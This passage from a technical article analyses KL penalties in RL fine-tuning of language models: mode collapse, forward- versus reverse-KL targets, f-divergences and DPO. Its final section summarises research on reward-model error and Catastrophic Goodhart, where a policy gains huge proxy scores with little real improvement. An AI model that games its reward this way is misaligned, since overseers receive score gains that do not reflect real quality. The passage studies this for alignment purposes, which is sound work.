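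They also describe Generative Distributional Control, which minimises forward KL to a target distribution and isn't equivalent to reinforcement learning. Its results are comparable to those of RLHF with a KL penalty, while reinforcement learning without the penalty degenerates. They conclude that RLHF works because it matches a target distribution. This is a good argument for having a target, but it doesn't show that the target is varied. With finite rewards, π* gives some probability to every response the reference policy can produce, but that probability may be extremely small.

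GX-Chen and colleagues examine how small it gets. If we divide π*(y₁) by π*(y₂), Z cancels, which leaves

log(π*(y₁)/π*(y₂)) = log(π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂)) + (r(y₁) − r(y₂))/β

So we can calculate how much more often π* gives one response than another without knowing anything about the rest. If the reference policy gives the two equally often, only the second term matters, and a small difference in reward can become an enormous difference in probability. For a reward gap of 0.1:

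| β | How many times more likely the better response is |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 |
| 0.1 | 2.7 |
| 0.01 | 22,000 |
| 0.001 | 2.7 × 10^43 |

GX-Chen and colleagues describe 0.001 as a commonly used value. At that strength, a policy that matched π* perfectly would in practice never give the second response, even if it was nearly as good.

When the two responses differ in both reward and reference probability, β decides which one is more likely. In one of their examples, the first has a reward of 0.75 and a log reference probability of about −4.05, and the second has a reward of 1 and a log reference probability of about −5.95. The reference policy therefore gives the first about 6.7 times as often. The two are equally likely under π* when

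β = (1 − 0.75)/(5.95 − 4.05) ≈ 0.132

At β = 0.15 the first response is still slightly more likely. At β = 0.10 the second is about 1.8 times as likely as the first, and at β = 0.01 it is about ten billion times as likely. A strong penalty keeps appreciable probability on both responses, but it also leaves more on bad ones.

This is consistent with the protection Korbak and colleagues describe, since raising β does move π* towards the reference policy. GX-Chen and colleagues show that the protection is weak when β is small compared with the differences in reward.

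The effect is especially serious when people disagree. A standard reward model sets the gap between two responses' scores to the log odds that a labeller prefers the first. If 80% of labellers prefer it, the gap is log 4. If the reference policy gives both responses equally often, then at β = 1 the target policy gives the majority's choice four times as often as the other, which matches the labellers. At β = 0.1, the ratio is 4^10, or about a million. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* traces this problem to using a single coefficient to control both the policy's entropy and its closeness to the reference, and proposes controlling them separately.

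GX-Chen and colleagues derive what happens if we add an entropy bonus with its own weight η. The target becomes proportional to

π_ref^(β/(β+η)) exp(r/(β+η))

The entropy bonus flattens the reference policy's probabilities and also weakens the effect of the reward. If the bonus's weight η equals the KL weight β, two equally rewarded proofs with an 80/20 ratio under the reference policy would move to 67/33. But without a KL penalty, an entropy bonus with a small weight still turns small reward gaps into huge differences in probability, just as a weak KL penalty does.

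### Right-or-wrong rewards

In RLVR, correct answers usually receive the same reward. The second term of the log-ratio formula is then zero for any two correct answers, so the ratio of their probabilities is the same under π* as under the reference policy, whatever the value of β.

GX-Chen and colleagues count this as another cause of mode collapse. They informally define a multimodal target as one that gives high probability to all high-reward responses. A target that keeps two correct proofs at 99/1 fails that definition, but if the reference policy also produced them at 99/1, training has not reduced the variety. In our example, the geometric proof rises from 10% of all responses to 17.6% because wrong answers become rarer. The claim that the objective is designed to collapse is therefore stronger for graded rewards than for right-or-wrong ones, where the target keeps whatever lack of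 variety the reference policy already had.

Dymetman shows that as β approaches zero, π* approaches the filtered model, which is the reference policy with all the wrong answers removed and the correct ones left in their original proportions. In our example, that is the policy in the third row of the first table. If β is exactly zero, however, this policy and one that always gives the algebraic proof score equally under the objective, since both have a reward of 1. With any positive β, the penalty favors the filtered model, because it has the smallest divergence from the reference among policies that are always right.

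The penalty needed for a given accuracy depends on the reference policy. To get a target that is right 90% of the time, β must be 0.455 if the reference policy is right half the time, but 0.228 if it is right only 10% of the time. Two models compared at the same β may therefore have targets with very different accuracies.

### Conditioning and approximation error

Even when the target is much narrower than the reference policy, the narrowing may have nothing to do with the mode-seeking behaviour of reverse KL. We can see this most clearly with a single continuous variable. Let the reference policy be a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, let the reward be −(y − 2)²/2, and set β to 1. The target is proportional to

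exp(−y²/2) × exp(−(y − 2)²/2) = exp(−(y − 1)² − 1)

which is a Gaussian with mean 1 and variance 1/2. If the policy can be any Gaussian, it can match this exactly. Training then halves its variance while KL(π||π*) falls to zero. Minimising forward KL to the same target would give the same policy.

A statistician would call this conditioning. The reward favours values near 2, so the target distribution moves towards 2 and becomes more concentrated, as a posterior often does after new data. A weaker penalty concentrates it further, and at β = 0.1 it has mean 1.82 and variance 0.09.

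The narrowing in variational Bayes is an approximation error. The best factorised fit to our two correlated variables was narrower than its target. The policy in this example is narrower than the reference policy but exactly as wide as its target.

Conditioning can also increase variety. If the reference policy produces two proofs in an 80/20 ratio and the rarer one's reward is 1.39β higher, π* produces them equally often. GX-Chen and colleagues base their proposed correction to the reward on this effect.

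To distinguish conditioning from approximation error, we have to compare the trained policy with π*. Both can lower the policy's entropy, so measuring how much variety it has lost since the start of training isn't enough. For any two responses, we can use the log-ratio formula to calculate their relative probability under π* from their rewards, their reference probabilities and β. If π* produces two proofs in an 80/20 ratio and the trained policy produces them in a 99/1 ratio, the difference is approximation error.

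Korbak and colleagues similarly separate choosing a target from approximating it, and point out that either step can go wrong. In his doctoral thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences*, Korbak (2024) treats RLHF as a special case of matching a distribution, so a developer who doesn't like π* could choose another target.

### How the variational problem could return

In *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025) take the opposite view to GX-Chen and colleagues. For right-or-wrong rewards, they argue that the target is fine and blame the loss of variety on using reverse KL to approximate it "within a restricted parametric family". This is the explanation from variational Bayes, applied to the correct divergence. It holds only if the policy misses its target, which could happen because the model has limited capacity or sees too few samples, or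 because training stops in the wrong place.

A language model is very flexible but may be unable to represent π*. It writes one token at a time, while a check on the finished answer can depend on all the tokens together. Dymetman cites a proof that some simple checks produce filtered models that no standard token-by-token model can match.

Suppose the reference policy uses an algebraic and a geometric method equally often, and the algebraic method gives a correct proof 90% of the time and the geometric one 80%. At small β, the target uses algebra about 53% of the time and geometry about 47%, and a policy that can learn to avoid the mistakes within each method can match it. If the policy can change only how often it uses each method, its best ratio of algebra to geometry is exp(0.1/β) to 1, which is about 22,000 to 1 at β = 0.01, even though the target is the same.

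The direction of the fit does matter here. Minimising forward KL to the same target would keep the split between methods at 53/47, but the policy would be right only about 85% of the time, compared with 90% for the reverse KL fit. Keeping the second method lowers accuracy because the policy can't produce the good geometric proofs without also producing the bad ones.

Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, prove a general result of this kind. They group responses into strategies, which are sets of responses that training tends to reinforce or suppress together, and assign each strategy a single fixed reward. If the best strategy's reward exceeds the second-best's by enough relative to β, the optimal policy uses the best strategy almost exclusively. With a reverse KL penalty, if the reference policy uses the best strategy 10% of the time, the optimal policy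 uses it at least 99% of the time when its reward lead is more than about 6.8β. The theorem also covers a penalty based on the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric variant of KL. The assumption of a single reward per strategy is important because it ignores the difference between right and wrong answers within a strategy.

Dymetman demonstrates the problem with a model small enough to calculate exactly. It writes sequences of three tokens from a vocabulary of three, and a sequence is correct if its first and last tokens match. The policy can see only the previous token when it chooses the next one, so it has no way to remember the first token. As β falls, the policy becomes almost always correct by giving up nearly all its variety:

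| β | Entropy of the policy (nats) | Most common output |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.52 | 0, 0, 0 (37%) |
| 0.2 | 1.10 | 0, 0, 0 (63%) |
| 0.1 | 0.22 | 0, 0, 0 (97%) |
| 0.01 | 0.04 | 0, 0, 0 (99.6%) |

The filtered model has an entropy of about 2.0 nats, so this goes far beyond what the target requires. Dymetman points out that the same family contains policies much closer to the filtered model. But the one that minimises forward KL is correct only about 39% of the time, slightly more than the reference policy's 35%. The example is also more restrictive than ordinary fine-tuning. The trained policy conditions on only one previous token and the reference policy on two, so the trained policy can't copy its reference as an ordinary policy could.

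**Incomplete optimisation.** When Dymetman conditions the policy on both previous tokens, the policy can represent the target exactly, but gradient descent still collapses at small β. Early in training, the reward rises fastest when the policy moves towards a single correct sequence, and the policy then gets stuck near it. Starting from a policy already trained with a moderate β greatly reduces the collapse, which suggests that the path of training causes it.

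A weak penalty also does little to preserve variety. In our first example, the filtered model scores 0.223β higher than the policy that always gives the algebraic proof. At β = 0.001, that difference is equivalent to a gain in accuracy of about 0.02 percentage points, so even a slight improvement in accuracy can outweigh the loss of the geometric proof.

Dymetman gives an example with five possible answers, three of them correct. One policy is right 93% of the time and keeps the correct answers in their reference proportions. Another is right 98% of the time but gives a single answer 88% of the time. Calculated from these figures, the second policy's reverse KL to π* is smaller than the first's when β is below about 0.064. The target π* would have a lower reverse KL than either, but a policy training toward it may first become like the narrower one.

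Training estimates the objective from a limited number of responses. Suppose the policy has drifted to producing 99% algebraic proofs and 1% geometric proofs, both correct, while the target is 80% and 20%. The penalty still favors a return to the target, since a geometric proof's KL-adjusted reward is 3.2β higher than an algebraic one's. But at β = 0.001 that bonus is only 0.0032, compared with a difference of 1 between a correct and an incorrect proof. And if training draws 16 proofs at a time from this policy, about 85% of the batches contain no geometric proof. Once a response is rare enough, the policy gets almost no information about it.

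These causes are hard to tell apart in a real language model. Kruszewski and colleagues kept the filtered model as the target and trained a 7-billion-parameter theorem prover with a range of divergences between forward and reverse KL. Divergences closer to forward KL gave better coverage over 256 attempts but worse accuracy on a single attempt, so the choice of divergence can matter even when the target doesn't change. But they acknowledge that the result could come from the family of policies or from the path of training. They suggest starting near forward KL and gradually moving to reverse KL. If the final policy kept more variety than one trained near reverse KL throughout, that would suggest the path of training was a cause.

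The analogy does not apply without a penalty, because π* is defined only for β > 0. Lambert makes the same point about the equivalence with reverse KL, and reports that the recipes for the language models GLM-5 and Kimi K3 omit the penalty.

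## What changes in theory when the penalty is reversed

Several of the papers that blame reverse KL for lost variety propose penalising forward KL instead. The objective becomes

J_fwd(π) = E_π[r(y)] − β KL(π_ref||π)

The penalty helps determine which policy is optimal, so reversing it changes the target of training. We can derive the new target exactly and compare it with π*.

### The best policy under a forward-KL penalty

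For a single prompt, only part of the penalty depends on π, and we can write the objective as

J_fwd(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) + β Σ π_ref(y) log π(y) + constant

*EMA Policy Gradient* (Zhang and Ba, 2026) points out that the first sum is ordinary reinforcement learning and the second is imitation of the reference policy's responses.

If we raise π(y) slightly, the objective rises at the rate r(y) + β π_ref(y)/π(y). The probabilities must sum to one, so raising one response means lowering another. At the best policy no such exchange helps, so the rate must be the same number, Λ, for every response:

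r(y) + β π_ref(y)/π(y) = Λ

Solving for π(y) gives

π(y) = β π_ref(y) / (Λ − r(y))

Λ must be larger than the highest reward, or some probabilities would be negative. Raising Λ lowers every probability, so only one value makes them sum to one. If we multiply both sides by Λ − r(y) and sum over all responses, we find that Λ is the policy's expected reward plus β.

In our earlier example, the reference policy gave an algebraic proof 40% of the time, a geometric proof 10% and a wrong proof 50%. With a forward-KL penalty and β = 0.5, Λ is 1.309, and the best policy gives these proofs 64.7%, 16.2% and 19.1% of the time, respectively. With the reverse-KL penalty at the same β, the best policy gave them 70.5%, 17.6% and 11.9% of the time.

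The same formula appeared earlier in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization* (Grill et al., 2020), a study of AlphaZero, which chooses moves in board games by simulating what might follow. At each step AlphaZero explores the move with the highest score, which is the move's estimated value plus a bonus. The bonus is proportional to the probability that a neural network gave the move, divided by the share of simulations already spent on it. This score is the left-hand side of our equation for Λ. Exploring a move raises its share and lowers its score, so the scores tend to even out, and the shares approach the best policy under a forward-KL penalty. AlphaZero's designers wrote the rule by hand, without this objective in mind.

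Grill and colleagues call their penalty a "reversed" KL because its arguments are in the opposite order from the usual one in reinforcement learning. It is a forward KL because the trained distribution is the second argument.

*Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies* (2026) computes this policy with Newton's method, which is quick when we can list every move. A language model has too many possible responses to list, so in practice Λ stays unknown, but gradient training doesn't need it.

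### A multiplier that depends only on reward

The two KLs are both f-divergences. An f-divergence penalty has the form

D_f(π||π_ref) = Σ π_ref(y) f(π(y)/π_ref(y))

where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. Choosing f(t) = t log t gives reverse KL, and f(t) = −log t gives forward KL. The argument about exchanges works as before, and the best policy satisfies

r(y) − β f′(π(y)/π_ref(y)) = λ

for some constant λ. If f is smooth and strictly convex, its derivative f′ is always increasing, so we can invert it:

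π(y)/π_ref(y) = (f′)⁻¹((r(y) − λ)/β)

The only property of the response on the right-hand side is its reward. Two responses with equal rewards therefore get the same multiplier, however different they are and however often the reference policy gives each one. *Beyond Reverse KL* derived this relationship in 2023, and Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF*, give a full proof. Zhang and Ba list the multipliers for several penalties, with u standing for (r − λ)/β:

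| Penalty | Multiplier π/π_ref |
|---|---|
| Reverse KL | exp(u) |
| Forward KL | 1/(1 − u) |
| Squared Hellinger | 1/(1 − u)² |
| Jensen–Shannon | exp(2u)/(2 − exp(2u)) |
| Pearson chi-squared | 1 + u/2 |

The value of λ differs from row to row. For forward KL it is Λ − β, which is the policy's expected reward.

The first of the formula's two conditions is that the best policy gives some probability to everything the reference policy can produce. Both KLs guarantee this, but the Pearson multiplier is zero for any response whose reward is at least 2β below λ, so those responses get no probability.

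The second condition is strict convexity, which total variation lacks. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two distributions' probabilities. In our example with the 40/10/50 reference policy, if the penalty is total variation with β below 1, an optimal policy moves all the probability from wrong proofs to correct ones, but it can split the moved probability between algebraic and geometric proofs in any way. A policy that gives 90% algebraic and 10% geometric proofs scores the same as one that gives 40% algebraic and 60% geometric.

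### Right-or-wrong rewards

When every correct answer earns 1 and every wrong answer earns 0, there are only two multipliers, one for correct answers and one for wrong answers. The correct answers therefore keep the proportions they had under the reference policy. Our algebraic and geometric proofs stay at 80/20 under forward KL, reverse KL, Jensen–Shannon or any other penalty that meets the conditions, so reversing the penalty can't increase a rare correct answer's share among the correct answers.

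The wrong answers also keep their proportions among themselves, so how often the optimal policy is right determines the whole policy. On a single prompt, both directions give the same set of optimal policies as β varies, but a given policy is optimal at a different β in each direction. In both, the optimal policy approaches the reference policy as β grows large and the filtered model as β approaches zero.

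If p is the reference policy's success rate and s is the success rate we want, the required values are

reverse KL: β = 1/(log[s/(1 − s)] − log[p/(1 − p)])

forward KL: β = s(1 − s)/(s − p)

To go from 50% to 90%, we need β = 0.455 with reverse KL or β = 0.225 with forward KL. But these formulas depend on p differently, and a training run normally uses one β for all its prompts. The table shows what happens to harder and easier prompts if we match the penalties at p = 50%.

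| Reference success rate | Best policy, reverse KL (β = 0.455) | Best policy, forward KL (β = 0.225) |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 98.8% | 98.1% |
| 50% | 90% | 90% |
| 10% | 50% | 80% |
| 1% | 8% | 78% |

The reverse-KL penalty multiplies the odds of a correct answer by exp(1/β) on every prompt. Here that factor is 9, which isn't enough to make an answer with 1% probability common. Under the forward-KL penalty, the success rate approaches 1 − β as the reference success rate approaches zero, so even a very rare correct answer can receive most of the probability.

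GX-Chen and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which the reference policy never gives the best response. The reverse KL is infinite for any policy that gives it. Forward KL has no term for such a response, so the optimal policy can give it substantial probability if its reward is higher than that of every response the reference policy gives. With right-or-wrong rewards and β below 1, that probability is 1 − β. If several such responses tie for the highest reward, the objective doesn't determine how to divide the probability among them.

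These are properties of the best policy. Training might not find it on the hardest prompts, where most batches contain no correct answer to learn from.

### Three levels of reward

With more than two reward levels, the two directions give different policies even on a single prompt. Suppose a complete proof earns 1, a proof with a gap earns 0.5 and a wrong proof earns 0, and the reference policy produces them 20%, 30% and 50% of the time, respectively. Comparing the penalties at the same β would be misleading, so we set β = 0.2 for reverse KL and about 0.088 for forward KL, which gives both policies the same expected reward, 0.931.

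| Policy | Complete | With a gap | Wrong | Entropy (nats) | KL(π\|\|π_ref) | KL(π_ref\|\|π) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.200 | 0.300 | 0.500 | 1.03 | 0 | 0 |
| Best under reverse KL | 0.877 | 0.108 | 0.015 | 0.42 | 1.13 | 1.77 |
| Best under forward KL | 0.906 | 0.051 | 0.043 | 0.38 | 1.17 | 1.45 |

The forward-KL penalty leaves almost three times as many wrong proofs as the reverse-KL penalty, and half as many proofs with a gap. To earn the same expected reward despite the extra wrong proofs, the policy has to give complete proofs more often. Its entropy is slightly lower, so in this example the forward-KL penalty gives a less varied policy, even though people recommend it for variety.

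This happens because the two penalties' multipliers depend on reward differently. Under reverse KL, a proof with a gap has a multiplier exp(0.5/β) times that of a wrong proof, which is about 12 here and grows without limit as β falls. Under forward KL, the ratio is Λ/(Λ − 0.5), which stays below 2 however weak the penalty, because Λ is always above 1. Forward KL gives the best response a much larger multiplier than the rest, whose multipliers differ little.

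Which penalty is better depends on what the low-scoring responses are. If the middle response is an acceptable minority opinion and the worst is abuse, the reverse-KL penalty gives the better mixture. A developer who wants to keep low-scoring responses because the reward model might be wrong about them may prefer the forward-KL penalty.

Zhang and Ba show that we can also describe the change of direction as a change of rewards. The best policy under forward KL with reward r is the same as the best policy under reverse KL with the reward

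−β log(Λ − r) + constant

This function is increasing and convex, so it preserves the order of the rewards but stretches the differences near the top. In our example, the forward-KL penalty on rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0 gives the same policy as a reverse-KL penalty with β = 0.2 on rewards of about 0.79, 0.13 and 0. Converting in the other direction compresses the differences between high rewards. In both directions, the conversion changes from prompt to prompt because it depends on Λ, so no single conversion works for a whole training run.

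### Penalising forward KL and fitting by forward KL

Maximising the reverse-penalised objective is the same as minimising KL(π||π*), a reverse KL to a fixed target. GX-Chen and colleagues prove that maximising the forward-penalised objective is not equivalent to minimising a forward KL to any fixed target, including the objective's own best policy.

To see why, suppose the objective did have the same gradient as a forward KL to some target h. Raising π(y) reduces KL(h||π) at the rate h(y)/π(y), and it raises J_fwd at the rate r(y) + β π_ref(y)/π(y). These two rates would have to agree, apart from an overall scale and a constant added for every response, which has no effect because the probabilities sum to one. Solving for h, with the scale set to 1/β, gives

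h(y) = π_ref(y) + π(y)(r(y) − E_π[r])/β

The current policy π appears on the right-hand side, so h changes whenever the policy does. Rescaling doesn't remove this dependence unless all the rewards are equal. At small β, h can be negative for a low-scoring response, and then it isn't a probability distribution.

We can also calculate how far any policy falls short of the best one. If G is the best policy under the forward-KL penalty, then

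J_fwd(G) − J_fwd(π) = β Σ π_ref(y) [π(y)/G(y) − 1 − log(π(y)/G(y))]

The logarithm heavily penalizes the policy for leaving out a response, as in forward KL. But the penalty weights each response by its probability under the reference policy, whereas a forward KL to G would use its probability under G. The objective therefore encourages the policy to cover the responses the reference policy gives, which may include many that the reward discourages.

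The difference between using forward KL as a penalty and using it to fit a policy to a target matters when the policy can't match that target. In an earlier example, the reference policy used an algebraic and a geometric method equally often, with success rates of 90% and 80% respectively, and the fine-tuned policy could change only how often it used each method. The table shows how often it uses the geometric method under each of three objectives.

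| Objective | Geometry at β = 0.01 | Geometry at β = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| Reward with a reverse-KL penalty | 0.005% | almost never |
| Reward with a forward-KL penalty | 4.8% | 0.5% |
| Forward KL to π* | 47% | 47% |

The forward-KL penalty keeps much more geometry than the reverse-KL penalty, but the share it keeps still shrinks towards zero as β does. Fitting π* by forward KL keeps nearly half, but its success rate is 85%, compared with 89.5% for the forward-KL penalty at β = 0.01. A result about the penalty is therefore poor evidence about the fit, and vice versa, even though people describe both as "using forward KL".

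### Methods that fit a target by forward KL

Some methods minimise a forward KL to a target policy, including Generative Distributional Control, which Khalifa and colleagues introduced in 2021. Go, Korbak and colleagues (2023) describe how it works in *Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization*. The developer first defines the target p with a formula that scores any text. If the only requirement is that a text contain no curse words, p is the original model with every offending text removed and the relative probabilities of the others unchanged, which is the filtered model again.

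Other requirements concern the whole distribution. A developer might want half of a model's biographies to be about women. No fixed reward for individual texts expresses this directly, because there is nothing wrong with any particular biography of a man. Khalifa and colleagues instead multiply each text's probability by an exponential weight that depends on its features, and adjust the weights until the averages match their targets. If the original model writes about women 20% of the time, the odds have to rise by a factor of 4 to reach 50%, so a biography of a woman gets a weight of exp(1.39). The resulting distribution has the smallest KL(p||π_ref) of all distributions with the desired average.

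The second step trains the policy π to match p. Sampling from p is hard, so the method samples from π and weights each text by p/π, as some variational methods do. The update looks like ordinary reinforcement learning with p/π as the reward, except that this reward changes with the policy.

Go and colleagues extend this to every f-divergence. They prove that a developer can minimise D_f(π||p) by reinforcement learning with the reward −f′(π/p). The table gives this reward for three divergences. We have added a constant to each column so that the reward is zero when the policy and the target assign a text the same probability. The constant doesn't affect the average update.

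| Target probability divided by policy probability | Forward KL | Reverse KL | Jensen–Shannon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | −∞ | −0.69 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.69 | 0.41 |
| 100 | 99 | 4.6 | 3.9 |

Forward KL gives the policy a huge reward for producing a text to which it gives too little probability, and only a mild punishment for producing one that the target rules out. Reverse KL makes the reward mild and the punishment huge. Jensen–Shannon keeps both moderate.

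Go and colleagues stress that all of these divergences have the same minimum if the policy can represent p. Yet the choice mattered in their experiments on models of up to 1.5 billion parameters. On many targets, training with Jensen–Shannon even ended with a smaller forward KL to p than training with forward KL. This would be impossible if training always found the minimum, so the result must also depend on the path of optimisation. A plausible cause is that forward KL occasionally gives very large rewards, which make its updates noisy.

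Training on filtered samples is a simpler way to fit by forward KL. GX-Chen and colleagues show that the gradient of KL(π*||π) is the same as that of supervised fine-tuning on samples from π*. We can't usually sample from π* directly, but with right-or-wrong rewards and very small β it is close to the filtered model, which we can sample by drawing responses from the reference policy and throwing away the wrong ones. Supervised training on the rest then minimises a forward KL to the filtered model, apart from sampling error. GX-Chen and colleagues suggest that STaR and RAFT, which fine-tune a model on its own high-scoring responses, can be read this way. If the reference policy is right only 1% of the time, though, we need about a hundred samples for each one we keep.

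A method can also combine the two directions. *FERPO* (2026) derives a target by limiting the reverse KL from the policy that collected the data and imposing an entropy requirement, then fits the new policy to that target by forward KL. We therefore have to specify whether we mean the constraint or the fit when we say which direction such a method uses.

### Preference methods with other divergences

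Most of the interest in changing the penalty's direction came from direct preference optimisation (DPO), a 2023 method that trains the policy on pairs of responses that people have compared, without a separate reward model. Under a reverse-KL penalty, a policy π is optimal for the reward β log(π/π_ref) plus a constant, so DPO treats that expression as the policy's implied reward and adjusts the policy until the implied rewards predict people's choices. The constant is unknown, but it cancels because the standard preference model depends only on the difference between two rewards.

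*Beyond Reverse KL* generalises this to other divergences under the name f-DPO. An obvious way to write the best policy includes a normalising factor inside f′, where it doesn't cancel. Wang and colleagues' solution was to use the form with an additive constant, as above, which makes the implied reward

β f′(π/π_ref) + constant

This works for forward and reverse KL, Jensen–Shannon, and the α-divergences between the two KLs. The proof excludes total variation because its f′ has no inverse. It also excludes the plain chi-squared divergence, because some responses can then have zero probability, which adds a term that doesn't cancel.

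For forward KL, the implied reward is −β π_ref/π plus a constant. Starting from the reference policy, making the preferred response more likely can widen the gap between the two implied rewards by at most β, while making the rejected response less likely can widen it without limit. With reverse KL, doubling the preferred response's probability widens the gap by the same amount as halving the rejected one's.

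Suppose 80% of labellers prefer one of two responses, the reference policy gives both equally often, and β is 0.1. As we saw, the reverse-KL optimum makes the majority's choice about a million times as likely as the minority's. Under forward KL it is only about 28 times as likely, which preserves the minority's choice far better. But this comparison uses the same β for both, and with only two responses, varying β produces the same set of policies in either direction. Reverse KL with β = 0.417 would also give a ratio of about 28 to one. Changing the direction in an experiment while holding β fixed can therefore make a stronger effective penalty look like an effect of direction.

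*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) repeats the mode-seeking explanation from *Beyond Reverse KL*. The survey also summarises EXO, a method whose developers argue that DPO minimises a forward KL when it approximates the optimal policy, and that this introduces bias. The two criticisms are compatible, because the first concerns the penalty that defines DPO's target and the second concerns how DPO fits that target. But if EXO's developers are right, the mode-seeking explanation describes DPO poorly.

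Wu and colleagues prove bounds on how quickly RLHF can learn under forward and reverse KL penalties. In their setting, the algorithm repeatedly chooses two responses, receives a person's preference between them and updates its estimate of the reward. For one of their algorithms, the total shortfall from the best policy over T rounds grows no faster than log T. For another, the remaining shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/T. *KL-Regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* had earlier given a slower guarantee for forward KL, 1/√T, although it also considered a different measure of the shortfall.

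The divergence still affects the constant in front of these rates, because it determines how sensitive the best policy is to errors in the estimated reward. Wu and colleagues measure this sensitivity as the percentage change in a response's multiplier for a small change in its reward, relative to the strength of the penalty. It is always 1 for reverse KL, but for forward KL, by their formula, it equals the multiplier itself, so it is high for responses that training has made much more common. In our three-level example, it is 4.5 for a complete proof and 0.09 for a wrong one. A small overestimate of the best response's reward therefore changes the forward-KL policy a lot.

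This makes their guarantee weaker for forward KL, although a weaker upper bound doesn't prove that learning is slower. Adding the two KLs gives a sensitivity below 1 and a better guarantee than either has alone. In simulations with ten possible responses, Wu and colleagues found that both this sum and a mixture of reverse KL and chi-squared left smaller shortfalls than reverse KL alone.

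## What each direction charges for adding and for dropping behaviour

Training can add responses that the reference policy almost never gives and drop responses that it gives regularly. Reverse and forward KL penalize these two changes very differently. The difference matters most when the reward is wrong, because training may then add bad responses that score high or drop good ones that score low.

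### The price of a single change

Suppose the reference policy gives a response with probability 10^-20 and the trained policy gives it 1% of the time, reducing every other response in proportion. The two penalties are

reverse KL: 0.01 log(0.01/10^-20) + 0.99 log 0.99 = 0.414 − 0.010 = 0.40

forward KL: 10^-20 log(10^-20/0.01) + log(1/0.99) = 0.01

Now suppose training cuts a response from 1% to 10^-20 and scales up the rest. This swaps the two distributions from the previous case, so the forward and reverse KL values swap too. The table also gives the chi-squared divergence, Σ (π − π_ref)²/π_ref.

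| Change | Reverse KL | Forward KL | Chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding: 10^-20 to 1% | 0.40 | 0.01 | 10^16 |
| Dropping: 1% to 10^-20 | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.01 |

The reverse-KL penalty for adding a response grows slowly as the response gets rarer, by 0.023 nats for every factor of ten. The forward-KL penalty hardly depends on rarity, because nearly all of it comes from the 1% of probability that the other responses lose. The chi-squared penalty grows in proportion to rarity.

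To compare these increases in KL with rewards, we multiply them by β. Moving 1% of the probability to a new response raises the expected reward by 1% of that response's advantage over the average. At β = 0.1, the change improves the objective under reverse KL only if the advantage is more than about 4, which is impossible when rewards run from 0 to 1. Under forward KL, an advantage of 0.1 is enough. A weak reverse-KL penalty also allows the change, since at β = 0.001 the advantage only has to exceed 0.04.

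Reverse KL does much less to prevent dropping. At β = 0.1, cutting the 1% response to almost nothing is worthwhile if it scores just 0.1 below the others, whereas under forward KL it would have to score about 4 below them. The response might be a useful warning whose reward score is slightly too low.

### How much of the reference policy survives

The best policy under a forward-KL penalty multiplies each response's reference probability by β/(Λ − r), where Λ is the policy's expected reward plus β. Let R be the difference between the highest and lowest rewards. The expected reward can't exceed the highest reward, so Λ − r is at most β + R, and

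π(y) ≥ π_ref(y) × β/(β + R)

Every response therefore keeps at least this fraction of its reference probability, however low its reward. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, the fraction is 9.1%. Under reverse KL, the corresponding minimum is exp(−R/β), which is 0.0045% for the same values.

Suppose the reference policy gives a harmful response 1% of the time, and the reward is 0 for that response and 1 for everything else. At β = 0.1, the best policy gives the harmful response about 0.09% of the time under forward KL and about 0.00005% of the time under reverse KL. If people sent a million such prompts a day, they would get about 900 harmful responses a day under forward KL and about one every two days under reverse KL.

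As before, the comparison depends on using the same β for both penalties. A reverse-KL penalty with β = 0.42 would also leave the harmful response at 0.09%. But forward KL would need a β of about 0.00005 to make the harmful response as rare as reverse KL makes it at β = 0.1. The penalty would then no longer discourage new responses, because an advantage of 0.00005 would be enough to make the 1% addition above worthwhile.

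Keeping every behaviour is useful when a low score may be a mistake, but harmful when the developer is confident that a behaviour is bad and even rare cases do damage, such as giving instructions for making a weapon or leaking private data. The floor is the same in both cases because it depends only on β and the range of rewards. It can also be too low to protect good behaviour. At β = 0.001, the probability of a useful response could fall from 1 in 100 under the reference policy to 1 in 100,000.

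### Very large reward errors

According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the usual reason for the KL penalty is still to protect against errors in the reward model. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that this protection depends on how common very large errors are. They treat the reward model's score as true quality plus an error, and distinguish light-tailed errors from heavy-tailed ones, for which the chance of exceeding a threshold t falls more slowly than any exponential as t grows.

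If the reference policy's scores are heavy-tailed, then for any target average score and any positive limit on reverse KL, some policy provably reaches the target within the limit. The proof is to move a little probability to responses that score above a threshold t, then raise t. The table below shows why this works by comparing a heavy-tailed distribution, in which the chance of exceeding t is 1/t³, with a light-tailed one, in which it is e^−t. In each row, enough probability is moved to raise the average score by at least 10.

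| Scores | Probability moved | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy-tailed, above 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| Heavy-tailed, above 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 0.00001 |
| Light-tailed, above 1,000 | 1% | 9.9 | 0.01 |
| Light-tailed, above 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 10.0 | 0.00001 |

When scores are heavy-tailed, the reverse KL needed for the same gain falls towards zero. If true quality is light-tailed, such a small divergence leaves almost no room for quality to improve, so the policy can have an enormous score and be no better than the reference. When scores are light-tailed, the reverse KL needed stays near 10. The forward KL needed falls towards zero in both cases, so a forward-KL penalty has this weakness whenever scores have no upper limit.

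The theorem shows that such policies exist, but Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that training may not find them. Such policies can't exist when the reward is bounded, so the result doesn't apply to the right-or-wrong rewards of RLVR. Kwa and colleagues also prove that the optimal policy's true quality grows without limit as β falls, provided that quality and error are independent and both light-tailed, and that quality has no upper limit.

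They also tested two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The scores looked mostly light-tailed, although the larger model's scores on random text were ambiguous. They then searched for text that the larger model would overrate. A policy that produced their highest-scoring text 1% of the time would have a reverse KL of 13.35 nats and gain less than 0.03 in average score, which is a very small gain for so much divergence.

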